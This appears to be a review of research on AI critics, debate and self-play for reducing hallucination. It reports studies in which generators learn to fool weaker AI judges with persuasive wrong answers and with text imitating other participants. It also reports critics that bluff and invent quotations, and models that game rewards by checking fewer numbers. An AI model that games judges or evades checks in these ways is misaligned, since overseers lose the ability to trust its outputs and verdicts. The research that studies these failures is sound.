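In one of the programming problems, a critique helped the judge find an error it had otherwise missed. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected nodes, with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of all its subtrees. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program's opening check accepted smaller totals. Without the critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and a trivial case, found that they worked, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge devised a new test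 with three nodes, worked through it and found the error.

But the gpt-oss judge dismissed a different correct objection. The program it was judging printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right output was 1. The critic said that the program failed on that input, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge replied with a table in which it claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

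To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Among correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67% and 53%. The judges in the successful pairings checked at least 88% of the time in both formats. No person verified Claude's labels, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

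Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can support this explanation but not establish it as a law. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one fails. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so the researchers can't fully separate the conditions from general ability. The critic and judge always came from the same developer. A judge from another developer might notice different errors or find the critic harder to follow.

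### Flaws found and flaws invented

A critic's usefulness depends on how many real flaws it finds and how many it makes up. A critic that objects to every answer will catch every error, but its objections won't help the judge tell false answers from true ones.

The same trade-off arises when the judge is a person. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) as evidence that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models. But the critics also reported problems that did not exist, so a person who trusted every critique would introduce new mistakes. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. A stronger critic may therefore only keep pace with a stronger generator.

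The counts published by Elasky and colleagues make it possible to calculate both rates for their five critics.

| Critic | Task | Wrong solutions it objected to | Right solutions it objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 73% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 63% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 49% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 47% | 4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120B had similar rates, but only Claude's judge benefited from the critic. The tasks differed, so the comparison is not controlled, but it fits the explanation that how much a critic helps depends on what the judge could already do alone.

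Critics invented flaws more often in code than in logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a made-up rule is hard to defend in a puzzle because anyone can test it against the example grids. A false account of what a program does is much more convincing to a judge that can't run it. In one case, a critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a counter, so it predicted the wrong output. When the generator pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace.

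Invented flaws become a bigger problem as answers become more accurate. Suppose a critic with Qwen3.5-122B's rates reads 100 factual claims, five of them false. It would catch three or four of the false claims and dispute four or five of the true ones, so more than half of its objections would be wrong. On the programming problems, where about a quarter of the solutions were wrong, about 85% of the same critic's objections were justified.

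### What this means for factual questions

A recalled fact, such as a date, may fail both conditions, since the critic may have the same gaps in knowledge as the judge and there are no steps to check. Even if a much larger critic knows more, the judge can only decide whether to trust it. If the judge always trusts the critic, its verdicts will be only as accurate as the critic's, and the developer could have asked the critic directly. Trust is also risky if the critic has learned to win arguments, because it can assert a wrong date as easily as a right one.

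There is little direct evidence on recalled facts. Kenton and colleagues included TruthfulQA among the tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, and read 12 TruthfulQA debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had exploited the ambiguity. In only one did the judge need outside information to decide. This suggests that a better judge could avoid some errors without a source. However, TruthfulQA mostly tests popular misconceptions, which a debater can often explain, and there is much less to explain about an obscure date.

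A critic may also argue less well for a truth that it doesn't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had models debate moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and found them more persuasive when they defended the position they already held. If the same is true of facts, a critic that wrongly believes Noether emigrated in 1923 will argue less persuasively for the correct date, 1933, than it would for 1923.

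A critic is more likely to help when it can cite a source. The closest test is the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which judges gained 6.9 points over their first answers. No group of judges read the sources without advisers, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the argument and how much from the evidence. The hidden-story experiments suggest that the evidence may account for much of it. If the source is a short encyclopedia entry, a judge might do just as well by reading it without a critic. A critic should be more useful when the source is long and the answer contains many claims, because it can direct the judge to the sentence that contradicts one of them.

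## How can a critic train a model to be more factual without human-labelled answers?

To improve the generator itself, developers can run a critic during training and turn its findings into rewards. This requires verdicts on many thousands of disputed claims. Without human labels, the source of these verdicts limits which errors training can remove. For example, if the model has learned a wrong date, checking an encyclopedia can expose the error, but checking whether copies of the model agree can't, because they have all learned the same date.

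### Looking up one suspicious claim

In RLAC, the method that Wu and colleagues built around a critic that searches for the weakest claim, Wikipedia decides. They chose 170 people from a collection of Wikipedia biographies, trained on 120 of them and kept 50 for testing. A round of training works like this:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of each person.
2. The critic makes four accusations against each biography. In each one it picks the sentence with the clearest error, gives a reason and restates the false claim in at most eight words.
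3. The validator checks that the sentence really makes that claim, since the critic could otherwise win by misquoting the generator. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic scores 1 and the generator 0. If it is true, the generator scores 1 and the critic 0.
5. Both models learn from the results through direct preference optimization.

Suppose Emmy Noether were one of the 120 people. A biography that gave 1933 for her emigration and survived all four accusations could form a pair with one that gave 1923 and failed. Training then lowers the quantity

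loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a⁺) ÷ π₀(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻) ÷ π₀(a⁻))])

where a⁺ is the surviving biography and a⁻ the failed one. π is the probability that the generator now gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability it gave before the update. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the surviving biography becomes more likely and the failed one less likely. Nothing tells the generator that the date made the difference, so it has to pick this up from many such pairs. The critic learns from pairs too, each made of an accusation that held up and one that didn't.

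An untrained critic is not very good at finding factual errors. One biography described the scholar Amina Wadud as the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic disputed the statement that she is a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it instead disputed the claim about the mosque, because the prayer took place in a church hall. In the early rounds, the generator's factual precision fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before it began to rise.

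The main comparison is with FactTune, a method by Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues that also trains on automatic fact checks but has no critic. Wu and colleagues tested the FactTune-FS version, which splits each biography into claims and checks every one. They also tested ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each biography a single score without looking anything up. The table shows averages per biography for Qwen3-8B, which wrote eight sentences about each of the 50 test people.

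| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | none |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | none |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC removed about three-quarters of the false claims from the biographies and added correct ones, so precision did not rise simply because the model said less. The claims are about the real world, which makes the result directly relevant to hallucination.

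The main argument for the critic, as distinct from the lookups, is that it reduces the number of checks. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate claims, but RLAC checks only four accusations from the critic. With ten biographies for each of 120 people, that makes 4,800 checks a round, so the total of 76,800 corresponds to 16 rounds. Checking every claim also distorts the reward when claims overlap, because one mistake can count several times. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a sentence calling Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor can turn into half a dozen nearly identical claims.

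RLAC's precision is only 0.022 higher than FactTune-FS's, and FactTune-FS kept slightly more correct claims. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, each with a standard deviation of about 0.016. RLAC's advantage is therefore probably real, but most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from checking claims against Wikipedia, which both methods do.

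Both methods used FActScore to check claims during training and to measure precision afterwards. If FActScore tends to accept vague claims, or to reject true ones that Wikipedia leaves out, the generator can learn to adapt to these biases and score higher without becoming more factual.

Training on checks of claims about 120 people improved the generator's biographies of 50 others, though it can't have taught the generator when those others were born. The generator probably learned which kinds of claim it tends to get wrong and replaced them with claims it was surer of. That would fit the results, in which false claims fell by nearly nine per biography while correct ones rose by fewer than two.

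### What happens if the critic stops learning

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of RLAC separately on Qwen3-4B, again with eight sentences. In one version they replaced the Wikipedia verdicts with random ones. In another they kept the real verdicts but froze the critic, so only the generator learned.

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
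| RLAC with random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| RLAC with a fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| RLAC with a trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

With random verdicts the contest achieved nothing. An opponent therefore doesn't produce accuracy by itself, and the information has to come from the validator.

The generator reached slightly higher precision with a fixed critic than with a trained one, partly by dropping correct claims, and it ended with fewer correct claims than it had before training. With the trained critic, it wrote about five more claims per biography, and 78% of the extra claims were correct. Which critic is better depends on the use, since a reader who wants as few errors as possible might prefer the shorter biography.

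A fixed critic's objections also become less useful during training. The share of its accusations that targeted true claims soon rose to about 81%, which suggests that the generator had learned to avoid the errors this critic looks for. With the trained critic, the share rose more slowly, to about 60%, so about four in ten accusations were still correct late in training.

Wu and colleagues found something similar in code, where the critic proposes an input meant to make a program fail. Over three rounds, the share of proposals that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a fixed critic but stayed above 39% with a trained one. The generator solved 92.1% of a standard set of programming problems after training with the fixed critic and 93.3% after training with the trained one. This difference is small, and the study tested code rather than factual claims.

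RLAC did not need people to mark the biographies, but it still relied on human work in the form of Wikipedia and a list of people it covers. A developer training a model on company records or recent case law would need an equally reliable source for those and a tool that can search it.

### A blind check against supplied documents

The prompt often already contains the relevant source. In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions from retrieved documents, and have it play three roles. The solver reads the question and the documents and writes an answer. The proposer sees only that answer and turns each important number in it into a question. The checker answers each of these questions several times from the documents, without seeing the solver's answer, and a majority vote decides the value of each number.

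This resembles the blind check in Chain-of-Verification, but the checker reads documents instead of relying on memory, and the outcome is used to train the model instead of correcting one answer.

In one training example, the question was about the symptoms of a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe, and came with eight abstracts. The solver wrote that 52–59% of patients have hallucinations, 89% have a type of muscle jerk, and the illness is associated with eating soursop, a fruit. The proposer wrote five questions, all about percentages. None tested the claim about soursop, because Li and colleagues' prompts deal only with numbers.

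Even the check on numbers was not completely blind. One question asked for the lower end of the range for the percentage of patients with hallucinations, which revealed that the answer contained a range. The checker found 52% for one group of patients and 59% for another, and accepted them as the two ends. A reader of the solver's answer could easily read the range as an estimate for all patients.

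The solver's answer earns

R = 0 if every number matches the checker's, and −1 otherwise

and the checker's answers receive the same reward, so the model learns both roles at once. This rewards agreement between the two, not correctness. If the model misreads a table the same way in both roles, it receives no penalty. The documents make this less likely than it would be with recalled dates, because the checker has to find each number again and state the evidence for it.

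Li and colleagues trained the model on about 4,700 biomedical questions or 9,000 general ones, with their documents but without reference answers. Llama-3.1-8B's share of consistent answers rose from about 55% to 75% across two benchmarks of faithfulness to documents. Human labels still had some influence on this figure, because the researchers saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the highest average score on the test benchmarks, which also inflates the result somewhat.

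### All or nothing, or in proportion?

Li and colleagues compared their reward with a proportional reward, equal to minus the fraction of numbers that fail to match. An answer with one wrong number out of ten gets −0.1 under the proportional reward and −1 under theirs. The figures below are percentages after training on the general questions. The first column is the average over four tests of faithfulness to documents, and the second is the average over three tests that require combining facts from several documents.

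| Reward | Faithfulness | Multi-document questions |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 75.8 | 28.3 |
| All or nothing | 78.8 | 37.8 |

The stricter reward did better on both faithfulness and answering difficult questions, though its advantage in faithfulness was much smaller. The proportional reward was ahead by a fraction of a point on one of the four faithfulness tests.

Li and colleagues also tried giving 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for any other, instead of 0 and −1. The two scales differ only by a constant, so they rank every answer identically. Yet after training on the biomedical questions, the average over all seven tests was 50.4% with the 1/0 scale and 59.1% with the 0/−1 scale. They suggest that perfect answers are rare early in training, so a penalty gives a stronger corrective signal. The gap between the scales is larger than the 5.8 points that separate the all-or-nothing reward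 from the proportional one over the same tests, so details of the training procedure evidently matter at least as much as how strict the reward is.

A model can also game each reward. It can shrink a proportional penalty by padding its answer with numbers that are easy to get right. One error among ten numbers lowers the reward by 0.1, while the same error among 20 lowers it by 0.05. Under the all-or-nothing reward, every additional number is another chance to fail, so the model can improve its chances by having fewer numbers checked.

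Li and colleagues observed the second kind of gaming. The proposer asked fewer questions as training went on, and the decline was steeper when the checker was also learning. A model playing all three roles can raise its reward by not asking about the doubtful numbers, without becoming more faithful. Li and colleagues largely stopped the decline by instructing the proposer to ask a minimum number of questions, such as three.

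A minimum of three questions is a weak safeguard for a long answer, since three easy ones satisfy it. It also doesn't stop the solver from leaving numbers out. To detect that, a developer would have to count the correct facts in the answers, as Wu and colleagues did for biographies.

### Supported by the documents, but is it right?

A claim can have support in documents and still be false. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in medicine and law without a critic. In medicine, the model writes a diagnosis and its reasoning from a patient's hospital record. A second, fixed model scores whether the reasoning follows from or contradicts each section of the record, and the strongest score in either direction becomes the reward for support. A separate reward depends on whether the diagnosis matches the one the hospital recorded.

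The two rewards measure different things, because a diagnosis can be correct without clear support in the evidence. Before training, only 56.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct diagnoses had such support. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, training raised the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported from 31.8% to 61.6%.

This shows that a fixed checker with good documents can achieve a lot without an opponent. But Tamo and colleagues needed 3,700 training cases with known diagnoses. Hospitals had recorded these for their own purposes, so nobody had to grade the model's answers. A developer in a field without such records couldn't use the method unchanged.

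### Teaching a model to act on its own doubts

When there is no encyclopedia or document to check against, the remaining evidence is how the model behaves when it answers again. Self-critique uses this evidence at inference, which takes several calls for each question. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) present VeriFY, a method that produces written examples of a model checking itself and then trains the same model to write such checks before it answers.

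One of their examples starts with the question of who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. The model answered Eisenhower. A stronger model then wrote a checking question, asking which leader held office in the year the strip first appeared. The model, which couldn't see its first answer, said Truman. It then answered the original question again, this time with the checking question and its answer in view, and again said Truman. A judge model found that the first and last answers disagreed, so the example ends with the model saying that it doesn't know enough to answer. If they had agreed, the example would have ended with the answer.

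Truman is correct, so the model had found the right answer and was trained not to give it. This is the drawback of relying on consistency, because a disagreement between answers shows that one of them is wrong but not which one.

Training on such an example carries an obvious danger. The text contains the false statement about Eisenhower, and a model trained to reproduce the text may learn the falsehood along with the checking. Altinisik and colleagues therefore leave false answers out of the training objective:

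loss = −Σ log p(token | question and everything written so far)

where the sum runs only over tokens in the parts of the example that contain no false answer. The model still reads "Eisenhower" as context for the later steps, but training doesn't make it more likely to write it.

The table shows how this affected Gemma-2-9B's results on trivia questions like those it trained on, as percentages of all questions. "Simple abstention training" teaches a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. "Repeated sampling" requires no training. The model declines when several of its answers to the same question disagree.

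| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Simple abstention training | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 |
| Repeated sampling | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| VeriFY, false answers included in the loss | 70.5 | 6.6 | 22.9 |
| VeriFY, false answers left out | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 |

VeriFY more than halved the wrong answers and lost few of the right ones. For this model, it did only slightly better than repeated sampling, and its main advantage is that the model needs one pass instead of many. It beat repeated sampling by much more with some smaller models, because those models couldn't reliably compare their own samples.

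In five of the eight models that Altinisik and colleagues tested, including this one, training on the complete examples gave fewer wrong answers than leaving the false answers out of the loss. Trained this way, the models were more cautious and declined more questions that they could have answered. Leaving the false answers out mostly improved coverage.

VeriFY also relies on human answers, despite its use of self-checking. The questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with reference answers. Altinisik and colleagues kept an example only if the first answer was correct and the later one agreed with it, or if the first was incorrect and the later one disagreed. They needed the reference answers to tell whether the first answer was correct. People wrote those answers for a quiz, not to grade this model, but applying the method to a new subject would require reference answers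 for that subject.

The selection also excludes errors that the model repeats consistently. If a model has firmly learned the wrong year for Noether's emigration, such as 1923, it will give that year both times, and the example will drop out of the training set because the answers agree. The model is therefore never trained on cases where it confidently repeated a mistake, and it learns to treat agreement with itself as a reason to answer.

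Developers also can't use one set of examples for every model. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples that Gemma-2-9B had produced, it declined only 0.3% of questions. The examples record which facts one model is uncertain about. A model from another family is uncertain about different facts, so it learns from the mismatched examples to answer almost everything.

### Training on what the copies agree on

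VeriFY treats disagreement as a reason to decline to answer. Another option is to train the model to agree with the majority. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. The answers that match the majority become preferred examples, and the others become rejected ones. The method uses no reference answers, so it is the only one here that needs nothing from people except the questions.

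On competition mathematics, training raised the single-answer accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 22.9% to 46.0%, and the accuracy of the majority after debate from 32.8% to 59.7%. Much of the improvement after debate depended on learning from the contrast between majority and minority. When the model only imitated the majority's reasoning, accuracy after debate reached just 34.1%.

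Some of this improvement may come from the experimental conditions. To save computation, Samanta and colleagues compressed the models and limited each answer to 256 tokens, which is tight for competition mathematics. A model could improve considerably just by learning to finish within the limit. They report that the improvement persists without the limit and without the compression, so the conditions can't explain all of it.

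Their six tests cover mathematics, science questions and common sense, and none of them measures the number of false claims in a longer text. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025) likewise trains models on the outcome of debates among models, and it also tests mainly reasoning. In mathematics, the majority should be right more often than a single answer, because mistakes tend to scatter across many wrong results while correct calculations all give the same one.

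Facts that a model has learned wrongly behave differently. Suppose that it answers 1923 in 70% of its attempts at Noether's emigration and 1933 in the other 30%. If a share p of answers say 1923, the majority among three independent answers will say so with probability

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which comes to 78% for p = 70%. The wrong year therefore wins most debates, and any copy that answered 1933 in those debates supplies a rejected example. If each round of training brought single answers into line with the previous round's majority, the share giving 1923 would go from 70% to 78%, then to 88% and 96%.

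Training on agreement strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, right or wrong. It would push a model that gives the right year 70% of the time towards always giving it. Average accuracy can therefore rise even as particular errors become harder to correct. When all three copies agree from the start, there is no minority answer to contrast with the majority, so training leaves a unanimous error unchanged.

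This training can also make hallucinations harder to detect later. Before training, three answers in ten disagreed about the date, so a method such as SelfCheckGPT could have flagged it as doubtful. After training, hardly any would disagree, and the model would look much more certain while being just as wrong about Noether. Samanta and colleagues treat higher consistency as one of the aims of training, which is reasonable for mathematics, but for recalled facts it can remove the only sign that the model may be wrong.

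Samanta and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that when small models reason poorly, combining their answers can compound the noise instead of cancelling it. Debate is meant to prevent this, but when an answer is only a date, the copies have no argument to examine.

### A detector trained against a writer of false claims

The methods described so far train the model that writes the answers. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, instead train a detector, which reads an answer alongside its source documents and marks the parts that the documents don't support. Such a detector could serve as a critic or supply a training reward. It is hard to find enough false answers to train it on, especially ones that aren't too easy to spot.

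Their solution is a generator whose task is to write false answers. Both models start as copies of the same one. The detector first learns from RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people have marked the hallucinations. The generator then receives a question with its documents and writes a plausible answer that the documents contradict or don't support. The detector, which stays fixed during this stage, makes ten attempts to catch it. The generator's reward is

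reward = 1 − (share of attempts that catch the false claim), or 0 if none do

so a falsehood that the detector catches three times in ten earns 0.7, and one that it always catches earns nothing. Falsehoods that the detector never catches earn nothing either, because it couldn't learn from them. Next the generator stays fixed, and the detector trains on the new falsehoods mixed with faithful answers. Then the cycle starts again.

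The generator can earn its reward by writing a true answer, because the detector will mostly report no hallucination and the reward counts each such report as a missed hallucination. Yang and colleagues therefore give the reward only if the response leaves out the known correct answer or names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the documents. The generator then began writing evasive answers, such as naming a chemist when the question asked for the year of the chemist's death. These leave out the correct answer without saying anything false, so Yang and colleagues added a penalty for them.

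They then removed the safeguards. Without the conditions on the reward, the generator earned a positive reward on all 500 test prompts, but none of the ten responses they read contained a hallucination. With every safeguard in place, nine of ten responses contained one, and only 91 of the 500 test responses earned a reward. Ten responses are too few to estimate exact rates, but the difference between none and nine is unlikely to be due to chance.

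A detector trained on human labels had an average F1 score of 78.9 on RAGTruth, and one round of self-play raised it to 80.5. Yang and colleagues also trained a version that explains its reasoning. Three rounds of self-play raised that version's score from 67.4 to 74.3, whereas further training on the human-labelled examples alone raised it to 70.1. It still scored lower than the simpler detector had before self-play.

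As in RLAC, the opponent had to keep learning for the training to keep working. On a wider collection of 11 tests, a small detector's average score rose from 82.5 to 83.3 after one round against a fixed generator, then fell to 73.6 after a second. When the generator was learning too, the detector scored 83.8 after the first round and 84.4 after the second. Repeated training on the same kind of falsehood apparently makes a detector worse at recognising other kinds.

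The method relies on some human-made data, although Yang and colleagues describe the loop as needing no external supervision. Their description is true of the explanations, which the detector produces itself. But the detector starts with hallucinations that people marked, and the check that stops the generator from cheating uses the reference answers from HotpotQA, a set of questions that people wrote. The method removes the need for people to mark more examples as the detector improves.

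## Does training against an AI judge reward accuracy or persuasion?

When a developer has no source text or reference answer to check against, the reward has to come from another model's judgment. The generator can then raise its reward by becoming more accurate or more persuasive. A critic might expose false answers, but it might also learn to mislead the judge.

The main experiments on this question used mathematics and coding problems and did not measure hallucination. A computer can check every answer in those subjects, so researchers can see when the judge is wrong.

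### Training debaters to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. The debates were about QuALITY questions on stories that the judge couldn't read. Two copies of Llama 3 8B each defended an assigned answer with quotations from the story, and the judge, a specially trained GPT-4 Turbo, estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Given two speeches for the same answer, training made the debater more likely to produce the one that left the judge more confident in that answer.

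On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate example debates. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, which argued without an opponent. This training raised how often the judge sided with the consultants from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves. Across stages of training, the debaters' win rates with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

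Refutation seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time after reading a speech for each answer, written by models that never saw each other's arguments. One-turn debates, which left no room for a reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. As in the earlier experiments with hidden stories, the judge benefited mostly from seeing the evidence for both answers.

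The debaters had to defend whichever answer they were assigned, so this experiment could not show whether such training makes a model's own answers more accurate. The judge was also trained on human verdicts from earlier debates, so some of the labels came from people.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the generator choose its own answer and measured how often that answer was correct. The generator was a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it, as a new model might surpass the older one that supervises it.

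The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Kenton and colleagues used half for training and the rest for testing. All the problems had reference answers, but the researchers used these only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

In each debate, the generator writes a solution, the critic writes a short critique of it, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. A single model plays both generator and critic under different prompts, and learns from both roles. It can reason privately before it writes. The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each debate. If r is the share of verdicts in the generator's favour, then

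generator's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

If six of eight verdicts favour the generator, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The critic's reward therefore rises whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one.

### How to tell when the judge is failing

A rising reward can mean better answers or a more gullible judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

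MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP counts the right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. This table uses invented numbers for a generator that gets 75 of 100 problems right.

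| | Fairly good judge | Generator fools the judge | Critic fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 75 | 65 | 74 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 25 | 10 | 23 | 1 |
| Generator's average reward | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 76% | 44% |
| MCC | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

When the generator convinces the judge to accept wrong answers, the judge's accuracy hardly drops, because most of the answers it accepts are right. But its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) drops sharply, and also drops when a critic convinces the judge to reject nearly everything.

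### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The table gives the highest accuracy on the test problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
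| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Reference answers give a rough upper limit for what a judge could achieve. The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and that limit:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The 45% corresponds to a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability after the peak more important. A developer without reference answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method whose accuracy declines afterwards may do damage before anyone notices.

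The results come from three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with reference answers. The four critic runs differed in their word limits or prompts. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

The runs also differed in speed. To keep training stable with two roles, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the generator's solutions. Slower training would delay hacking even if the critic had no effect, so a critic-free run at the same low rate would be a fairer comparison. Slower training can't easily explain the whole result, though. When Kenton and colleagues matched earlier and later versions of the generator and critic against each other, neither role was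 clearly improving after about 40% of training, and accuracy remained stable after that.

### How the generator fooled the judge

In one test case, a model trained without a critic gave a persuasive wrong answer late in training. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to find how many different orders the secretary might type the remaining letters in after lunch.

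The generator counted 2⁷ = 128 possibilities because any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile. It assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss might deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the older letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the correct total is 704. The judge went through the generator's argument, repeated its assumption and accepted 128.

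The generator's solution also contained a long commentary predicting that the judge and a critic would approve of it. About 90% of its answers contained text imitating other participants by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the same period, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights had not changed, so the generator had learned to write in a way that made the judge check less.

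Two remedies that required fewer resources failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster reward hacking. Making the generator write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy decline more steeply.

Hacking the judge also carries over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, performance on unseen problems fell much more when the reward came from reference answers than when it came from the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the generator's answers to many others.

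### The critic learns to persuade too

The critic's usual prompt was to act as an "Honest Broker", confirm correct solutions and avoid misleading the judge. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, because conceding earned no reward. A critic with a more combative prompt ended up behaving the same way. The reward also overrode dishonest instructions. A generator told to give convincing wrong answers learned to solve the problems instead, and reached a similar peak accuracy.

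Some of the trained critic's objections were very good. In one debate, the generator was minimising an expression and needed three positive numbers that were the solutions of a cubic equation. The critic pointed out that the equation had only one real solution at the generator's supposed minimum, so the three numbers didn't exist. The judge correctly rejected the answer. Other objections were quibbles, such as one about whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

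In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper. They attribute the critic's advantage to being able to adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the generator has to anticipate every possible attack.

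The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for exceeding the limit. Accuracy remained stable at all three lengths, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction of this kind, training through debate will usually end with the critic hacking the judge.

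A weaker judge made the problem worse. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem alone. The critic then mostly bluffed, including by inventing quotations from the generator's solution, and easily swayed the judge. The judge's verdicts got worse fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the generator could also rebut the critic. With the rebuttal, the generator became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and a critic, though adding a rebuttal did not help the stronger judge.

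Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps when it is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that became reasonably good at recognising them when they used reference answers to reward it for classifying solutions correctly. But when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to provide a clear reward or too resistant to changing its verdict.

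### When a biased judge still rewards accuracy

In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic did hack the judge. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. The critic learned to criticise solutions harshly whether or not they contained a mistake, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. Even so, the generator's accuracy kept rising, and it rose further than without a critic.

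This is possible because the generator learns from differences between rewards. If the judge accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, a right answer earns on average

a − b

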